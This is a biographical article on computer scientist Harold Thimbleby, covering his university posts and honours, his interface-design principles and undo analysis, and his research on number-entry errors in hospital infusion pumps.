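# Harold Thimbleby: career, books and work on computer safety in healthcare

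## Education, university posts and honours

Harold Thimbleby (born 19 July 1955) is a British computer scientist and an emeritus professor at Swansea University in Wales. His field is human–computer interaction (HCI), the study and design of how people use computers. He first worked on text editors and the programming of user interfaces. In the 2000s he turned to the safety of hospital computers, particularly infusion pumps, which deliver a drug or fluid to a patient at a rate that staff type in. He has also served as an expert witness in the trials of nurses whom hospitals accused on the basis of computer records. In *30 years of HCI, a Personal Reflection*, Alan Dix counts Thimbleby's medical research with Ann Blandford as part of a theoretical strand in British HCI that has lasted through periods when theory was out of fashion.

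Most of the early dates in Thimbleby's career come from an interview he gave to Elisabetta Mori in Cardiff on 16 January 2023. She interviewed him for Archives of IT, a British charity that collects the memories of people who worked in computing, which published the transcript as *Professor Harold Thimbleby* (2023). He was unsure of several years ("I would think '88"), and he is the only source for the dates at York, Stirling and Middlesex. From 2001 onwards, former colleagues and the institutions mostly confirm his dates.

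### From physics to computing

Thimbleby was programming by the age of about ten or eleven, on an Elliott 803 at the polytechnic in Rugby, but he considered it a hobby. He saw physics as his real subject and read it at Queen Elizabeth College, then a separate college of the University of London. The first-year laboratory had about twenty-five experiments, each with something wrong with it. In one, a pair of polarising filters was about half a degree out of line, so students' readings never matched the theory and their real task was to find out why. He later took the same approach with his own computer science students when they complained about faulty equipment.

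The laboratory also had a PDP-7 minicomputer, and he says his life as a computer scientist began with it. During term he ran the college's link to the university's mainframes. He spent one holiday as chief programmer at the Royal College of Art, where artists drew on a screen with a light pen. Until then he had mostly submitted decks of punched cards and waited for the results.

He took a master's degree in computer science at Queen Mary College, also in London, in 1977 and a PhD there in 1981. The laboratory's theme was "the office of the future", meaning windows, colour displays and mice. Thimbleby shared the general excitement about the machines, but as a physicist he wanted to know what evidence or theory supported the expectation that they would change offices. He looked for the theory in his doctorate. According to the written profile that Archives of IT (2023) based on the interview,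 he was also influenced by Peter Landin, a professor at Queen Mary who introduced him to formal methods, the use of mathematics to specify a program and prove or check what it does. Until then, Thimbleby had thought of programming as a knack he happened to have, with nothing in it as hard as general relativity. Landin convinced him that one could reason about real, useful programs, and that computer science was therefore a science.

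He spent about a year of his PhD at the technical university ETH Zurich. Niklaus Wirth, who designed the programming language Pascal, was building a computer there called Lilith. Thimbleby wrote its text editor, basing it closely on one he and the lecturer Richard Bornat had designed at Queen Mary. He recalled that the people around him, who worked on hardware and compilers, were "pretty disdainful" of user-interface problems, though they liked the editor.

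### How HCI passed from computer science to psychology

By Thimbleby's account, human–computer interaction (HCI) moved from computer science towards psychology while he was writing his thesis. When he started, the field had no settled name (people spoke of man–machine interaction), and almost everyone he dealt with was a computer scientist or a physicist who had become one, because the problem was getting an interactive system to work at all. By the time he finished, people would have described HCI as psychology and computer science together. The British government's Alvey programme, which funded research in advanced computing, began a couple of years later, and he says people then began to say that HCI simply *was* psychology.

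That was the view from a computer laboratory, and ergonomists tell it a little differently. Rachel Benedyk joined the Ergonomics Unit at University College London (UCL) in 1978. She recalled in Interfaces (2010), a magazine of the British Computer Society's HCI specialists, that the British HCI Group first met in the Unit in 1984 and that those attending came from ergonomics. The Unit's director, John Long, had been exploring the area with IBM since about 1974. Researchers in the human sciences were therefore working on the subject well before Thimbleby started his PhD, and the change around 1981 was probably in their numbers, money and organisation. Thimbleby knew some of this first-hand, because as a student he had gone to Long to learn how people type and correct their typos.

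Human-computer interaction has continued to broaden. Swansea University's *Example research projects from the Human-Computer Interaction Research Group* lists sociology, ethnography and linguistics among the contributing disciplines. Thimbleby welcomed psychologists as partners but has always held that the engineering must come first, as he argues in his book *Press On* (2007).

### York, Stirling and Middlesex

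After a year as a lecturer at Queen Mary, Thimbleby was offered a job setting up digital systems at St Bartholomew's Hospital in London and a lectureship in computer science at the University of York. He chose York, and began working on hospital computing only some twenty years later.

He stayed about six years, which fits a start in 1982 and a departure in 1988. He ran some of the department's Unix machines, and he met weekly with two psychologists, Andrew Monk and Nick Hammond, and two computer scientists, Michael Harrison and Colin Runciman, to discuss problems in HCI. An Alvey grant turned the meetings into what they called the Five Man Project. It aimed to state the loose rules of thumb that filled design manuals precisely enough to see whether they were compatible.

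When asked whether Britain had other such communities then, Thimbleby was "tempted to say no", but he went on to name ergonomics groups at Loughborough and UCL and the Applied Psychology Unit in Cambridge. Scotland had one as well. In Archives of IT's *Gilbert Cockton Full Interview Transcript* (2023), Cockton says he visited the artificial intelligence researchers in Edinburgh, found that they had no interest in empirical work or evaluation, and joined the Man Machine Interaction Group instead. Its director went on to co-direct a Scottish HCI Centre. York was therefore not the only such group, but Archives of IT reports that it was among the first to bring several disciplines to the subject.

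Around 1988 the University of Stirling offered Thimbleby its chair of computer science. He was attracted partly by the chance to work with Peter Henderson, a professor there, but when the offer came he learned that the chair was Henderson's own and that Henderson had left for Southampton. Thimbleby says little about his work at Stirling, but his textbook *User Interface Design* (1990) dates from these years. Some of the sabbaticals he remembers spending at the University of Calgary in Canada very likely do too. He gives no dates for them, but GroupLab's *Harold Thimbleby*, a list of papers kept by a Calgary research group, includes two that he wrote with colleagues there in 1991 and 1992. One of them, written with Saul Greenberg, is "The weak science of human-computer interaction".

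Thimbleby moved to Middlesex University in 1994. The university had advertised one chair and interviewed about ten people over several days. Near the end, the panel asked Thimbleby which of the other candidates he would like to work with, and he named Norman Revell. Revell, asked the same question, named Thimbleby. The university hired both and told them to divide the department between them. Revell took teaching and administration, and Thimbleby took research. By Thimbleby's count, they went from about six staff to twenty in a few years.

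Thimbleby also worked with Gary Marsden and Matt Jones on the menus and controls of mobile phones, which he thought needlessly confusing. They obtained several patents and took their designs to Motorola and Nokia. He says the companies agreed that the designs were better but did nothing with them.

### The UCL Interaction Centre

When Long retired from UCL in 2001, the Ergonomics Unit had no head. Thimbleby applied for the post and proposed replacing the unit with a centre that would combine psychology and computer science and study anything interactive with a computer in it. He called it the UCL Interaction Centre (UCLIC) and became its first director. He can date the appointment because he began a tour of American universities the day after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

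It is less clear than Thimbleby suggests how much of the plan was his. In Interfaces, Benedyk recalls that the psychology department had intended to close the Unit when Long left, that an independent review saved it in 1999, and that psychology then agreed to keep it only as a joint venture with computer science. Neither department would take on the whole cost. If she is right, UCL had decided on a joint venture before it looked for a director, and Thimbleby contributed the name, the ambition and an intellectual case for the arrangement.

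The arrangement was hard to run. By the time Thimbleby started, both of the department heads who had backed the centre had gone. Their departments belonged to different faculties, and each wanted the corridor that UCLIC occupied. He arrived one day to find that someone had changed the locks. He eventually did a deal with UCL's Hypnosis Group, which wanted to move into the psychology building, and UCLIC took over its larger rooms in Remax House. Benedyk dates this to about 2003. The new rooms were far from both departments, which suited some staff and frustrated others, and the lease had only four years left.

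The centre grew. Times Higher Education's *Anna Cox* (2003) reports the hiring of a lecturer with a doctorate in psychology and experience in a computer science department, the mixture UCLIC existed to encourage. But Thimbleby had had enough of "politicking rather than doing science", and he left in 2005. Benedyk describes the same trouble before and after him, which suggests that his complaint was not just one man's impatience. Long had spent half his time in the 1990s fighting off the department. Blandford, who had been Thimbleby's deputy and succeeded him, set conditions before she took the job because she had seen what went wrong.

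### The Gresham chair of geometry

During his first years at UCL, Thimbleby was also Professor of Geometry at Gresham College in London. Gresham College's *Professor Harold Thimbleby* gives his term as 2001 to 2004. The post is a public lectureship, as Gresham enrols no students and awards no degrees. On its page for a lecture by Thimbleby (2004), the college says it has provided free public teaching for more than 400 years. Its oldest chairs have kept their names since the foundation, which is why a computer scientist held one in geometry. Thimbleby kept the title of emeritus professor there, and in September 2009 he returned to give *Avoiding death by computer* (2009), a lecture about a fatal hospital error with a drug-delivery system.

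### Swansea

Jones, his collaborator at Middlesex, saw the vacancy at Swansea and suggested he apply. Thimbleby took up a chair there in 2005, a year that Benedyk confirms, and Jones followed. They founded the Future Interaction Technology Laboratory, or FIT Lab, as the university's HCI group. Thimbleby agrees with his interviewer that they founded it in 2005, but Swansea University dates it to 2006. The lab may have opened some months after he arrived.

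The Swansea group began, much as UCLIC had, with a corridor of offices and a room at the end where doctoral students could build things. It had ten staff in Swansea's submission to REF 2021, the national assessment of university research. Simon Robinson now leads it (Swansea University, *Professor Simon Robinson*). Matt Jones, like Thimbleby, has become a Gresham professor, holding the chair of information technology from 2025 (Gresham College, *Professor Matt Jones*). While at Swansea, Thimbleby joined Blandford at UCL and Paul Curzon at Queen Mary in a large research programme on medical devices, which led to his book *Fix IT* (2021).

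### Fellowships and awards

A speaker's biography from CTBH (2015), a research centre for technology and behavioural health in the United States, already lists nearly all of his personal honours, but without years. Only the Welsh fellowship has a year, 2013, which comes from the Learned Society of Wales's (2016) own list of Fellows.

| Honour | What it recognises | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Royal Society Wolfson Research Merit Award | Outstanding research; the money supplements a salary, to help a British university attract or keep a scientist | By April 2015 |
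| Royal Society Leverhulme Trust Senior Research Fellowship | A strong research proposal; it frees an academic from teaching and administration for up to a year | By April 2015 |
| Honorary Fellow, Royal College of Physicians (London) | Distinguished service to medicine or health | By April 2015 |
| Fellow, Royal College of Physicians of Edinburgh | Standing in medicine or a related field | By April 2015 |
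| Fellow, Learned Society of Wales | Excellence in a discipline; existing Fellows of the Welsh national academy elect new ones | 2013 |
| Honorary Fellow, Royal Society of Arts | A contribution to the arts, industry or society | By April 2015 |
| Fellow, Institution of Engineering and Technology | Senior professional achievement in engineering | By April 2015 |

It is unclear whether Thimbleby's Edinburgh fellowship is honorary. CTBH and Archives of IT both list him as an honorary fellow in London and a plain Fellow in Edinburgh. SKYbrary's *Harold Thimbleby*, a contributor's note on an aviation safety site, describes him as "an Honorary Fellow" of both colleges, but the wording is loose and the writer may have meant "Honorary" to apply only to London. The plain fellowship has better support, though this remains uncertain without the Edinburgh college's own record. SKYbrary also lists a fellowship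 of the Royal Society of Medicine.

The Royal College of Physicians says in *RCP Fix IT in healthcare prize* that the prize's £5,000 a year came from a donation by Thimbleby. Swansea University cites the prize as a testament to the influence of his book, but it is not an honour paid to him. He also funds the college's Harold Thimbleby award for digital transformation, again £5,000, for digital systems, medical technology or AI that make patients safer, reduce digital exclusion or improve staff well-being.

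Thimbleby once applied unsuccessfully for a fellowship to work on digital healthcare, his term for everything in healthcare that depends on software. He was competing against a candidate in photonics. He told Mori that photonics researchers knew one another and already agreed on what mattered, so the referees backed their colleague. Digital healthcare had no such community, and his own referees disagreed about whether he was taking the right approach. He thinks this was partly his own fault, because he had worked on problems and never built a network.

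### Emeritus professor

Thimbleby described himself as an emeritus professor in the January 2023 interview, by which time he had retired and moved to Cardiff. He gained the title sometime between then and May 2016, when the Learned Society of Wales still listed him as Professor of Computer Science. He is also See Change Fellow in Digital Health at Swansea, according to the author's note in The Nile's *Fix IT*. The note also describes him as an IT adviser to the Royal College of Physicians and an adviser to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, which regulates medical devices in Britain.

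Thimbleby has continued to publish since retiring. The online bibliography *Harold W. Thimbleby* lists at least 186 papers from 1980 to 2024 and none from 2025 or 2026. The two most recent are about the quality of the code that scientists rely on and interfaces for people unlike their designers. In 2024 he and his wife, Prue Thimbleby, also published *Patient Safety — Stories for a Digital World*, a free booklet that retells cases from *Fix IT* for a wider audience. The award he endowed is part of the Royal College of Physicians' awards scheme. The college revived its awards ceremony in July 2025 after a break that began with the pandemic, according to its *Celebrating innovation, compassion and impact* (2025).

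## Interface design as an engineering problem

Before he turned to healthcare, Thimbleby worked mainly on the idea that a designer can specify how an interface will behave, and find many of its faults, before anyone tries it out. He thought programmers could do this for an editor, a video recorder or a phone, much as an engineer can work out whether a beam will carry a load before the house is built.

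### An editor with nothing hidden

Thimbleby's work on interface design began with ded, the text editor that he and Richard Bornat developed at Queen Mary College. Bornat had arrived in 1977 with about a hundred pages of a book already typed in and no editor he liked, so he wrote one. Colleagues begged to use it. According to *The life and times of ded, text display editor* (Bornat and Thimbleby, 1989), nobody designed the program in advance. The pair worked out their principles as they went along and rewrote ded at least three times to fit them.

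The central principle came from a problem with curly brackets. The terminals had no key for them, so programmers typed a backslash and a round bracket, and the computer stored the pair as one curly bracket. They could also, with some trouble, store an actual backslash followed by a round bracket. The two looked identical on the screen, so the meaning of a line depended on how someone had typed it. In ded, two marks on the screen were two characters. The user edited a picture of the text, and the program turned the picture back into a file at the end.

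That decision settled many others. The cursor could go anywhere on the screen, including the blank area beyond the end of a line, and the up arrow moved it straight up. Each tab became the number of spaces it appeared to occupy. Spaces at the ends of lines were removed from the file because users couldn't see them. An unprintable control character appeared as a diamond and a letter, which the user could search for or change like any other text.

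Most modern word processors hide some information that users need. In his interview with Archives of IT, Thimbleby gave the example of an indented line in Microsoft Word. The indent may be a tab or a row of spaces, and the user has to remember which, because Word treats them differently. Word can display marks for both, but only if the user turns them on.

Editing text as a picture had drawbacks. If a user corrected "Grumbing" to "Grumbling" in a table of contents, the page number on that line moved one place to the right, out of its column, and the two designers found no fix that was consistent with their principles. The editor, ded, also destroyed the difference between tabs and spaces, which mattered in some programmers' files because another program treated them differently. The designers were not very sympathetic, since fellow programmers who disliked ded could write their own editor.

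Bornat and Thimbleby report that complete novices could use ded after a few minutes, and that the departmental secretaries came to use it all the time. They ran no experiment, and they admit that showing an editor is easy to use would take theories and experiments. There is better evidence that the design was clear. Bernard Sufrin at Oxford wrote a mathematical specification of a text editor, and Richard Miller, quoted in Bradshaw's *Anybody recognise this Unix editor?* (2011), recalled that it was essentially an abstract model of ded.

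### Generative principles

Designers in the early 1980s already had plenty of advice. Thimbleby remembered an enormous book of rules by Sid Smith of Mitre, an American research organisation, with entries such as "the delete key must delete characters" and "you must have undo". He called these rules ad hoc. Each covers a single feature, so following it doesn't help a designer with the next feature or with working out whether two rules conflict.

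In 1984 he proposed something stronger, which he called a generative user-engineering principle. According to Dix (1988), in *Abstract, generic models of interactive systems*, such a principle must apply to a large class of systems, have both an everyday wording and a formal one, and constrain the design so that a designer can derive features from it. "You edit a picture of your text" is one such principle. A formal version might be that if two files look the same on the screen, any key has the same visible effect on both. A programmer can work out from this how to handle tabs without looking up a rule on them.

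Another of these principles, "equal opportunity", came from Thimbleby's work with Colin Runciman at York. It lets the user type anything that the system can display. When a line was too wide for the screen, ded broke it and showed a diamond at the break, so a user could join two lines by typing a diamond at the end of the upper one. The designers did not manage this everywhere, and they regretted that the command that displayed a file's name did not let the user edit the name.

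### What undo means

Undo shows why a guideline is not enough. Someone types A and then B in an empty document, then presses undo, which removes the B. If they press undo again, the program could sensibly reverse the first undo and bring back the B, or it could go one step further back and remove the A. Either program would satisfy a guideline to provide undo, but a user who expects one behaviour and gets the other will lose work or at least be baffled.

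Mancini, Dix and Levialdi, in *Reflections on Undo*, found both kinds in real software. The Unix editor vi and version 5 of Word switched back and forth between two states, while the "back" command in Apple's HyperCard kept stepping into the past. They also present a proof that the trouble goes deeper than a choice between two conventions. Suppose a designer wants undo to obey two natural rules:

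- Any ordinary command followed by undo leaves the system exactly as it was.
- Undo followed by undo also leaves the system exactly as it was.

Undo can fully reverse every command, including another undo, only in a system with at most two states, which is too few for a useful editor. Suppose two identical computers show the letter A. One user types B and presses undo, while the other types C and presses undo. Each undo fully reverses the typing, so the computers are still identical. If both users press undo again, the second undo must reverse the first, so one screen has to show AB and the other AC. This is impossible because identical computers respond to the same key in the same way.

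Real editors avoid this problem by storing something that is not on the screen. After B and undo, the document looks as it did before, but the program still has the B stored. The designers of ded wanted to abolish this kind of hidden history, and they knew undo was a serious problem for them. Their solution was an undo command that displayed what it was about to reverse. It went back one keystroke at a time, so that accidentally undoing a lot of work would take a long time.

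Mancini and colleagues cite experiments in which experienced Word users found it very hard to predict what undo would do in some situations.

### The York project

Thimbleby's Five Man Project at York aimed to do this kind of analysis systematically. Its grant was titled "Mechanisms for Specification, Implementation and Evaluation of Interactive Systems", and the project employed younger researchers, including Dix. The group wrote mathematical models of whole classes of systems. The best known, the PIE model, leaves out the machine's internals and describes only the commands a user can enter, their effects, and the function that connects the two. The group could therefore state a principle once, before anyone had designed a particular system, and then apply it to many systems.

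One principle was predictability, which means that a user who comes back from making tea and has forgotten what they last typed can tell from the screen alone what the next key will do. Stated formally, this is a property that a design either has or lacks. Dix applied the group's principles to a small hypertext system with several windows, which took about fifty pages of formal specification and 10,000 lines of code. Andrew Monk, one of the psychologists, turned some of the ideas into a pencil-and-paper notation for designers who were not mathematicians.

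Dix thought formal principles could stop an interface from being fundamentally unusable but could not make it good. He wrote that the formal side of architecture can likewise show whether a building will fall down or leak, but not whether it will be pleasant to live in.

### Books and literate programming

Thimbleby also cared about how programmers explain their programs. He and Bornat had found a few bugs in ded just by writing its seventy-page manual. Donald Knuth, the American computer scientist, had proposed "literate programming", in which a programmer writes a single document that people can read as an essay and a computer can run. Thimbleby made cweb, a version of Knuth's system for the programming language C. His 1986 paper on using cweb, in The Computer Journal, won the British Computer Society's Wilkes Award.

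Thimbleby published two books in 1990. *HyperProgramming*, written with George Coulouris, who had led the laboratory at Queen Mary, is a guide to building interactive programs in HyperCard. *User Interface Design* is a 470-page textbook for people who design and program interactive systems. In it Thimbleby argues for designing from explicit principles and gives many examples of everyday machines that do not work the way their users imagine.

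*Press On* (2007) is aimed more at programmers. Thimbleby calls its subject "interaction programming", which applies computer science to designing and analysing the devices people use. He chose the term because he thinks "usability" and "user experience" suggest how a thing looks and feels more than how it works inside. He thinks programmers can see solutions that designers and users without technical knowledge would miss. The central chapters of *Press On* cover states and actions, then graphs, and then a framework for using them.

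### Counting button presses

The method treats a device as a graph, a diagram in which dots represent the device's states and arrows represent the button presses that move it between them. Thimbleby and Gow (2008) point out that any digital system has this form in principle. A task is a path from one state to another, and the shortest path is the most efficient way to do it. If there is no path, the user cannot do the task.

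A torch is a small example. It has four states (Off, Dim, Bright and Flash) and one button, Next, which steps through them in that order and then returns to Off. Going from Off to Bright takes two presses, but going from Bright back to Dim takes three, through Flash and Off. The manufacturer could add a second button, either one that goes straight to Off or one that goes back a step. A short program can count the presses needed for each of the twelve possible changes from one state to another.

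| Presses needed | Next only | Next and Off | Next and Back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off to Bright | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Bright to Dim | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Bright to Off | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Average of all twelve changes, by the shortest route | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Average of all twelve changes, pressing buttons at random | 2.0 | 5.3 | 3.3 |

The last row is for someone who doesn't know what the buttons do and presses them at random until the torch is in the state they want. Either extra button makes things worse for that person. Thimbleby, Cairns and Jones (2001) describe this kind of calculation in *Usability Analysis with Markov Models*. A Markov model assigns a probability to each button press, and these probabilities are used to calculate how many presses a user will need on average. They plotted this number against how much the user knows, and found that even a little knowledge can make a difference.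 This also suggests why designers misjudge their own products. They know the shortest routes, so few customers will ever find the device as easy to use as they do.

The same description of a device can also be used to produce its user manual and working code. In a Gresham lecture, Thimbleby simulated phones and video recorders as states and button presses, then generated both from the simulation, which ensures that the manual matches the machine.

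The mobile phones he had helped to redesign at Middlesex were well suited to such analysis. Thimbleby told Archives of IT that manufacturers never used the designs because companies want to sell things and did not think in these terms. He thinks phones stayed confusing until the iPhone. This is only his account, and a phone with shorter routes through its menus may not have sold any better, particularly if customers never compared menus in the shop.

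*Press On* won the Association of American Publishers' 2007 award for computer and information sciences, and the library magazine *Choice* named it an outstanding academic title for 2008. Ian Alexander, reviewing it in 2009, called it required reading for anyone designing user interfaces and also recommended it to students. A programmer who had read only the introduction wrote in *What interaction programming is, and why it matters* (2008) that it had finally given him a name for his interests. Both writers were already sympathetic to the idea that programmers should care about users.

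### Engineering before psychology

Thimbleby told Archives of IT that, if he took an "arrogant position", he would say that one has to get the engineering right before studying the psychology. In steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. People respond to what a device actually does, so a study of its users is also a study of the device.
2. Many devices have faults that a programmer can find without any users, such as a state with no way out or an undo whose meaning nobody decided.
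3. When a device has such faults, an experimenter cannot easily tell whether the results reflect human psychology or the faults.
4. User testing tends to come late, when changes are expensive and the people who built the product resist them.

So programmers should analyse and repair the device first, and psychologists should then study what analysis cannot settle, such as whether people like it.

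User-centred designers usually object that a correct design can still be wrong for its users. The figures in the torch table are all correct, but to choose a torch to make, the manufacturer also has to know who will buy it and what they will do with it. A Back button lets a cyclist go from Off to Flash in one press, while an Off button is better for someone who mostly switches from Bright to Off. The programmers who wanted to keep their tabs had much the same complaint about ded.

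Thimbleby accepts part of this. In *From premature semantics to mature interaction programming*, Cairns and Thimbleby (2017) acknowledge that a reliable program may correctly implement the wrong thing. They blame the growing separation between programmers and the people who design interfaces, which can equally produce an attractive program that does not work. The chapter on ded gives an earlier reply, that one needs a reasonable system before one can experiment on it and that most of the effort goes into building that system. He and Bornat had added improvements, used them for some weeks and then removed them because they did not work well in practice.

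This is a good answer to anyone who hopes that testing will fix a badly built device. It is a weaker answer to designers who watch people at work before any device exists, because there are no engineering faults yet to distort what they see. It seems fairest to read "engineering first" as a rule about testing, since it is much harder to defend as a rule about deciding what to build.

In "The weak science of human-computer interaction", Greenberg and Thimbleby argued that HCI needs science, though science alone is not enough, and that researchers were doing it inadequately. Researchers had few theories and few hypotheses that ran a real risk of being wrong, found it hard to repeat one another's experiments, and drew conclusions too general for their results. In the later "Usability Evaluation Considered Harmful (Some of the Time)", Greenberg and Buxton accepted that evaluation is important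 but said it could do harm when done "by rule" rather than "by thought", especially early in a design.

Others distrusted calls for a stricter science. In reply to a similar appeal by Allen Newell and Stuart Card, Carroll (1986), a researcher at IBM, wrote that discarding methods in this way had usually left a science with fewer ideas and less evidence. HCI has a particular difficulty because its devices change so quickly. Bornat and Thimbleby guessed that by the time ergonomists could say what a text editor should be like, nobody would want to listen, because users would have moved on to newer technology. An experiment on the menus of a 1990s phone is of little use once those phones have gone, but the proof about undo still applies to any editor that has an undo command.

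## Infusion pumps, typing errors and the book Fix IT

Thimbleby became interested in medical devices while he was at UCL. A car knocked one of his master's students off a motorcycle and drove over him, and Thimbleby visited him in intensive care. Somebody had stuck a Post-it note reading "Don't press this button" on one of the student's infusion pumps. Thimbleby wondered what would happen if the note fell off. He bought one of the pumps with grant money and listed about thirty faults.

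Some of these might have had a clinical purpose Thimbleby didn't understand, so he asked some anaesthetists. He spent about a week in scrubs, acting as a porter, and sat in on six major operations. Some piece of computer technology went wrong in every one. During one operation the ventilator crashed while the patient was paralysed and could not breathe unaided. The anaesthetist sighed, rebooted it and typed the patient's details in again. When Thimbleby asked whether he would report it, the anaesthetist replied that the patient was all right.

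Thimbleby gave this account himself to Archives of IT, and told a shorter version in ICT&health's *Digital health is exciting, but it also has life-threatening bugs* (2022). Six operations are too few to give a failure rate. But the anaesthetist's reply helps explain why better figures are scarce, since nobody counts failures that staff fix and don't report.

### Use error

A use error is a wrong action or result when using a device. *Computer Bugs in Hospitals* (Thomas and Thimbleby, 2018) prefers the term to "user error", which assumes that the user is at fault. *Making healthcare safer by understanding, designing and buying better IT* (Thimbleby, Lewis and Williams, 2015) gives a practical reason for using it. Once investigators have somebody to blame, they tend to stop looking for other causes, so the device stays as it was and the error happens again.

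A slip is when someone knows the right number but presses the wrong key. A device's design can cause slips, or let them through by accepting whatever the user types. It can also produce a wrong number when the user presses the right keys.

The pump Thimbleby bought could drop a digit if the user paused while typing a number. If a nurse who wants a rate of 25 mL per hour types 2, pauses for about five seconds and then types 5, the pump discards the 2 and accepts a rate of 5, so the patient gets a fifth of the intended dose. In *Reducing number entry errors*, Thimbleby and Cairns (2010) found the same kind of fault in the Graseby 3400, a widely used hospital pump, which reset after about four seconds without warning.

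They also discuss a death reported to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States. An Alaris pump was running at 68 mL per hour instead of the 6.8 that the doctor had ordered, and the patient died the next day. At that rate, a day's supply runs out in under two and a half hours. The pump had not malfunctioned, but its decimal point key needed a harder press than the digits did, and the pump did not signal whether the press had registered. The nurse may therefore have made a slip that the design encouraged and the pump accepted. The pump's log could not show whether this had happened, because such logs record the number the device used and not the keys that the nurse pressed.

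### What devices do with a bad number

Thimbleby and Cairns typed 1.2.3, which has two decimal points, into a range of devices and programs. It has no sensible meaning as a number, so the safe response would be to reject it.

| Device or program | Number it used | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Graseby 3400 infusion pump | 1.3 | The second point wipes out the first decimal digit |
| Graseby 500 infusion pump | 1.2 | It drops everything after the first decimal digit |
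| Casio HS-8V calculator | 1.23 | It ignores the second point |
| Xeloda 71CRCL calculator for kidney function | 123 | It ignores every point, though its keypad has a decimal point key |
| Microsoft Excel | 0 | It stores the entry as text, which can count as zero |
| Wolfram Alpha search engine | 6 | It multiplies 1 by 2 by 3 |

The Graseby 3400's manual said that number entry worked "like a calculator".

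Some pumps also mishandled valid numbers. Thimbleby and colleagues report that the Baxter Colleague 3 turned 100.5 into 1005 and the B-Braun Infusomat turned 0.01 into 0.1. On the Zimed syringe driver, pressing the cursor key once too often could turn 0.1 into 1000. None of the three warned the user. Manufacturers may have corrected these faults since 2015, though Thimbleby's team noted that an update would leave hospitals with two versions of the same pump for a time.

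### Blocking invalid numbers

In an out-by-ten error, the number the device acts on is at least ten times larger or smaller than the number the user intended. Thimbleby and Cairns designed a keypad to catch some of these errors. Its screen starts blank, whereas many devices show "0." before anyone has typed anything. On those devices a nurse who presses 5 may get either 5 or 0.5, depending on whether someone has already pressed the decimal point. After each key press, the program checks what is on the screen:

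- If it is a valid number, the user can enter it.
- If it is the start of a valid number, such as "0.", the program shows that more must follow.
- If it cannot become a valid number, the device beeps, the screen turns red and the user has to correct it.

The rules come mainly from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American organisation. It tells staff to write 0.5 rather than .5, and 1 rather than 1.0, because a reader who misses the decimal point will see 5 or 10. Thimbleby and Cairns added rules against second decimal points and unnecessary leading zeros.

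Nobody had good data on how often people mistype numbers, so the researchers calculated the keypad's benefit. One program took every number from 0.01 to 99.99 and worked through the possible ways of mistyping it. The first results surprised them, so they used three different methods, and each programmed independently. They concluded that the keypad would roughly halve out-by-ten errors.

The share of errors the keypad stops ranges from 33% to 55%, depending much more on which wrong key people hit than on how often they hit one. It stops about half if people end a number too early (for example, by hitting Enter) about five times as often as they hit a wrong digit or decimal point. It stops about a third if they end a number early only half as often as they hit a wrong digit or point. Thimbleby and Cairns considered both cases realistic but had no measurements to choose between them.

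The keypad would not have stopped the nurse from entering 68, which is a valid number. Thimbleby and Cairns also acknowledged that a beep might embarrass staff and cause more errors, that people might take less care with a device they thought was safe, and that some might just keep typing until the warning went away.

### A hundred million simulated entries

Even an error that the user notices can lead to a wrong dose. Suppose someone wants to enter 1.5 and presses the decimal point twice. Many devices ignore the second point. The user presses delete to remove the extra point, but this removes the only one, so typing 5 makes the number 15.

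Thimbleby, Oladimeji and Cairns (2015), in *Unreliable numbers*, tested how much such designs matter with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a process many times with random variations. It worked as follows:

1. The program picked a number at random and turned it into a series of key presses.
2. It introduced typing errors at random. A key could be repeated, missing, swapped with its neighbour, replaced by another or added by accident, and all five errors were equally likely.
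3. The simulated user noticed some of the errors and corrected them.
4. The program compared the final number with the intended one.

They simulated 100 million entries on each of eight designs, and varied how often the user failed to notice an error.

| Design | In use in 2015? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delete key skips decimal points; extra points ignored | Yes | Wrong numbers even if the user notices every error |
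| Delete key works; extra points ignored | Yes, including on the iPhone | Wrong numbers even if the user notices every error |
| Delete key and decimal points both work | Yes | Errors only when the user misses something |
| No delete key, only clear | Yes | Slightly safer than a working delete key |
| Repeated keys need confirming | Proposed | Safer than the four designs in use |
| ISMP rules enforced | Proposed | Safer still; the best for general use |
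| ISMP rules enforced, with perfect re-entry | Hypothetical | Shows the most that the rules could achieve |
| Number must be within five times the intended one | Proposed | Safer than the four designs in use |

The ranking was the same however attentive the simulated user was, so a hospital could choose the safer design without first measuring how careful its nurses are. The design without a delete key did well because its users have to clear the whole number and start again after a mistake, which leaves fewer opportunities for several corrections to go wrong in one number. Thimbleby and colleagues recommend training staff to clear and re-enter the number on any device.

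### From wrong numbers to harmed patients

The simulation counted every wrong number as equally harmful, so typing 6.9 for 6.8 was as bad as typing 68. This makes sense for a patient's identity number but much less for a dose. The simulation also left out people who misread the prescription and then type the wrong number without a slip. The study shows that some designs turn a properly corrected entry into a wrong one, and it can rank designs by how often this happens. But harm also depends on the drug, the patient and how soon somebody notices the error, and the model included none of these.

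Estimates of the harm caused by infusion errors differ widely. Thimbleby and Cairns cite one that put deaths from programming errors on a single model of pain-relief pump at between 65 and 667 a year in the United States. The review *Implementation of Smart Infusion Pumps* reports recent studies in which at most 1.1% of the infusion errors and discrepancies were potentially harmful, and none would have kept a patient in hospital longer. Both could be right, because the first estimate works out at no more than one death for every 33,000 patients, and researchers watching infusions on a few wards would probably never see one.

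The uncertainty is greater for hospital computers as a whole. Thomas and Thimbleby found that computers were involved in 0.2% of incidents in an Australian database and almost 25% of medication errors in an American one. They assumed a figure of 1% and applied it to 88,000 deaths involving preventable harm, which gave 880 deaths a year in England. They had scaled the 88,000 down from a disputed American estimate, while official British figures recorded 10,800 cases of serious harm or death. They also say there has been "virtually no systematic research" on whether computer faults cause the harm, so the figure of 880 is best treated as an illustration.

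### The CHI+MED programme

Thimbleby first had a small grant to study pumps. He then worked on a much larger programme, CHI+MED (Computer-Human Interaction for Medical Devices), with Blandford at UCL, who led it, and Curzon at Queen Mary. City University also took part. Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council gave the programme £5,792,050 for the period from 1 October 2009 to 30 September 2015, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *$9.7 Million Grant Funds Interactive Medical Devices Research* (2009).

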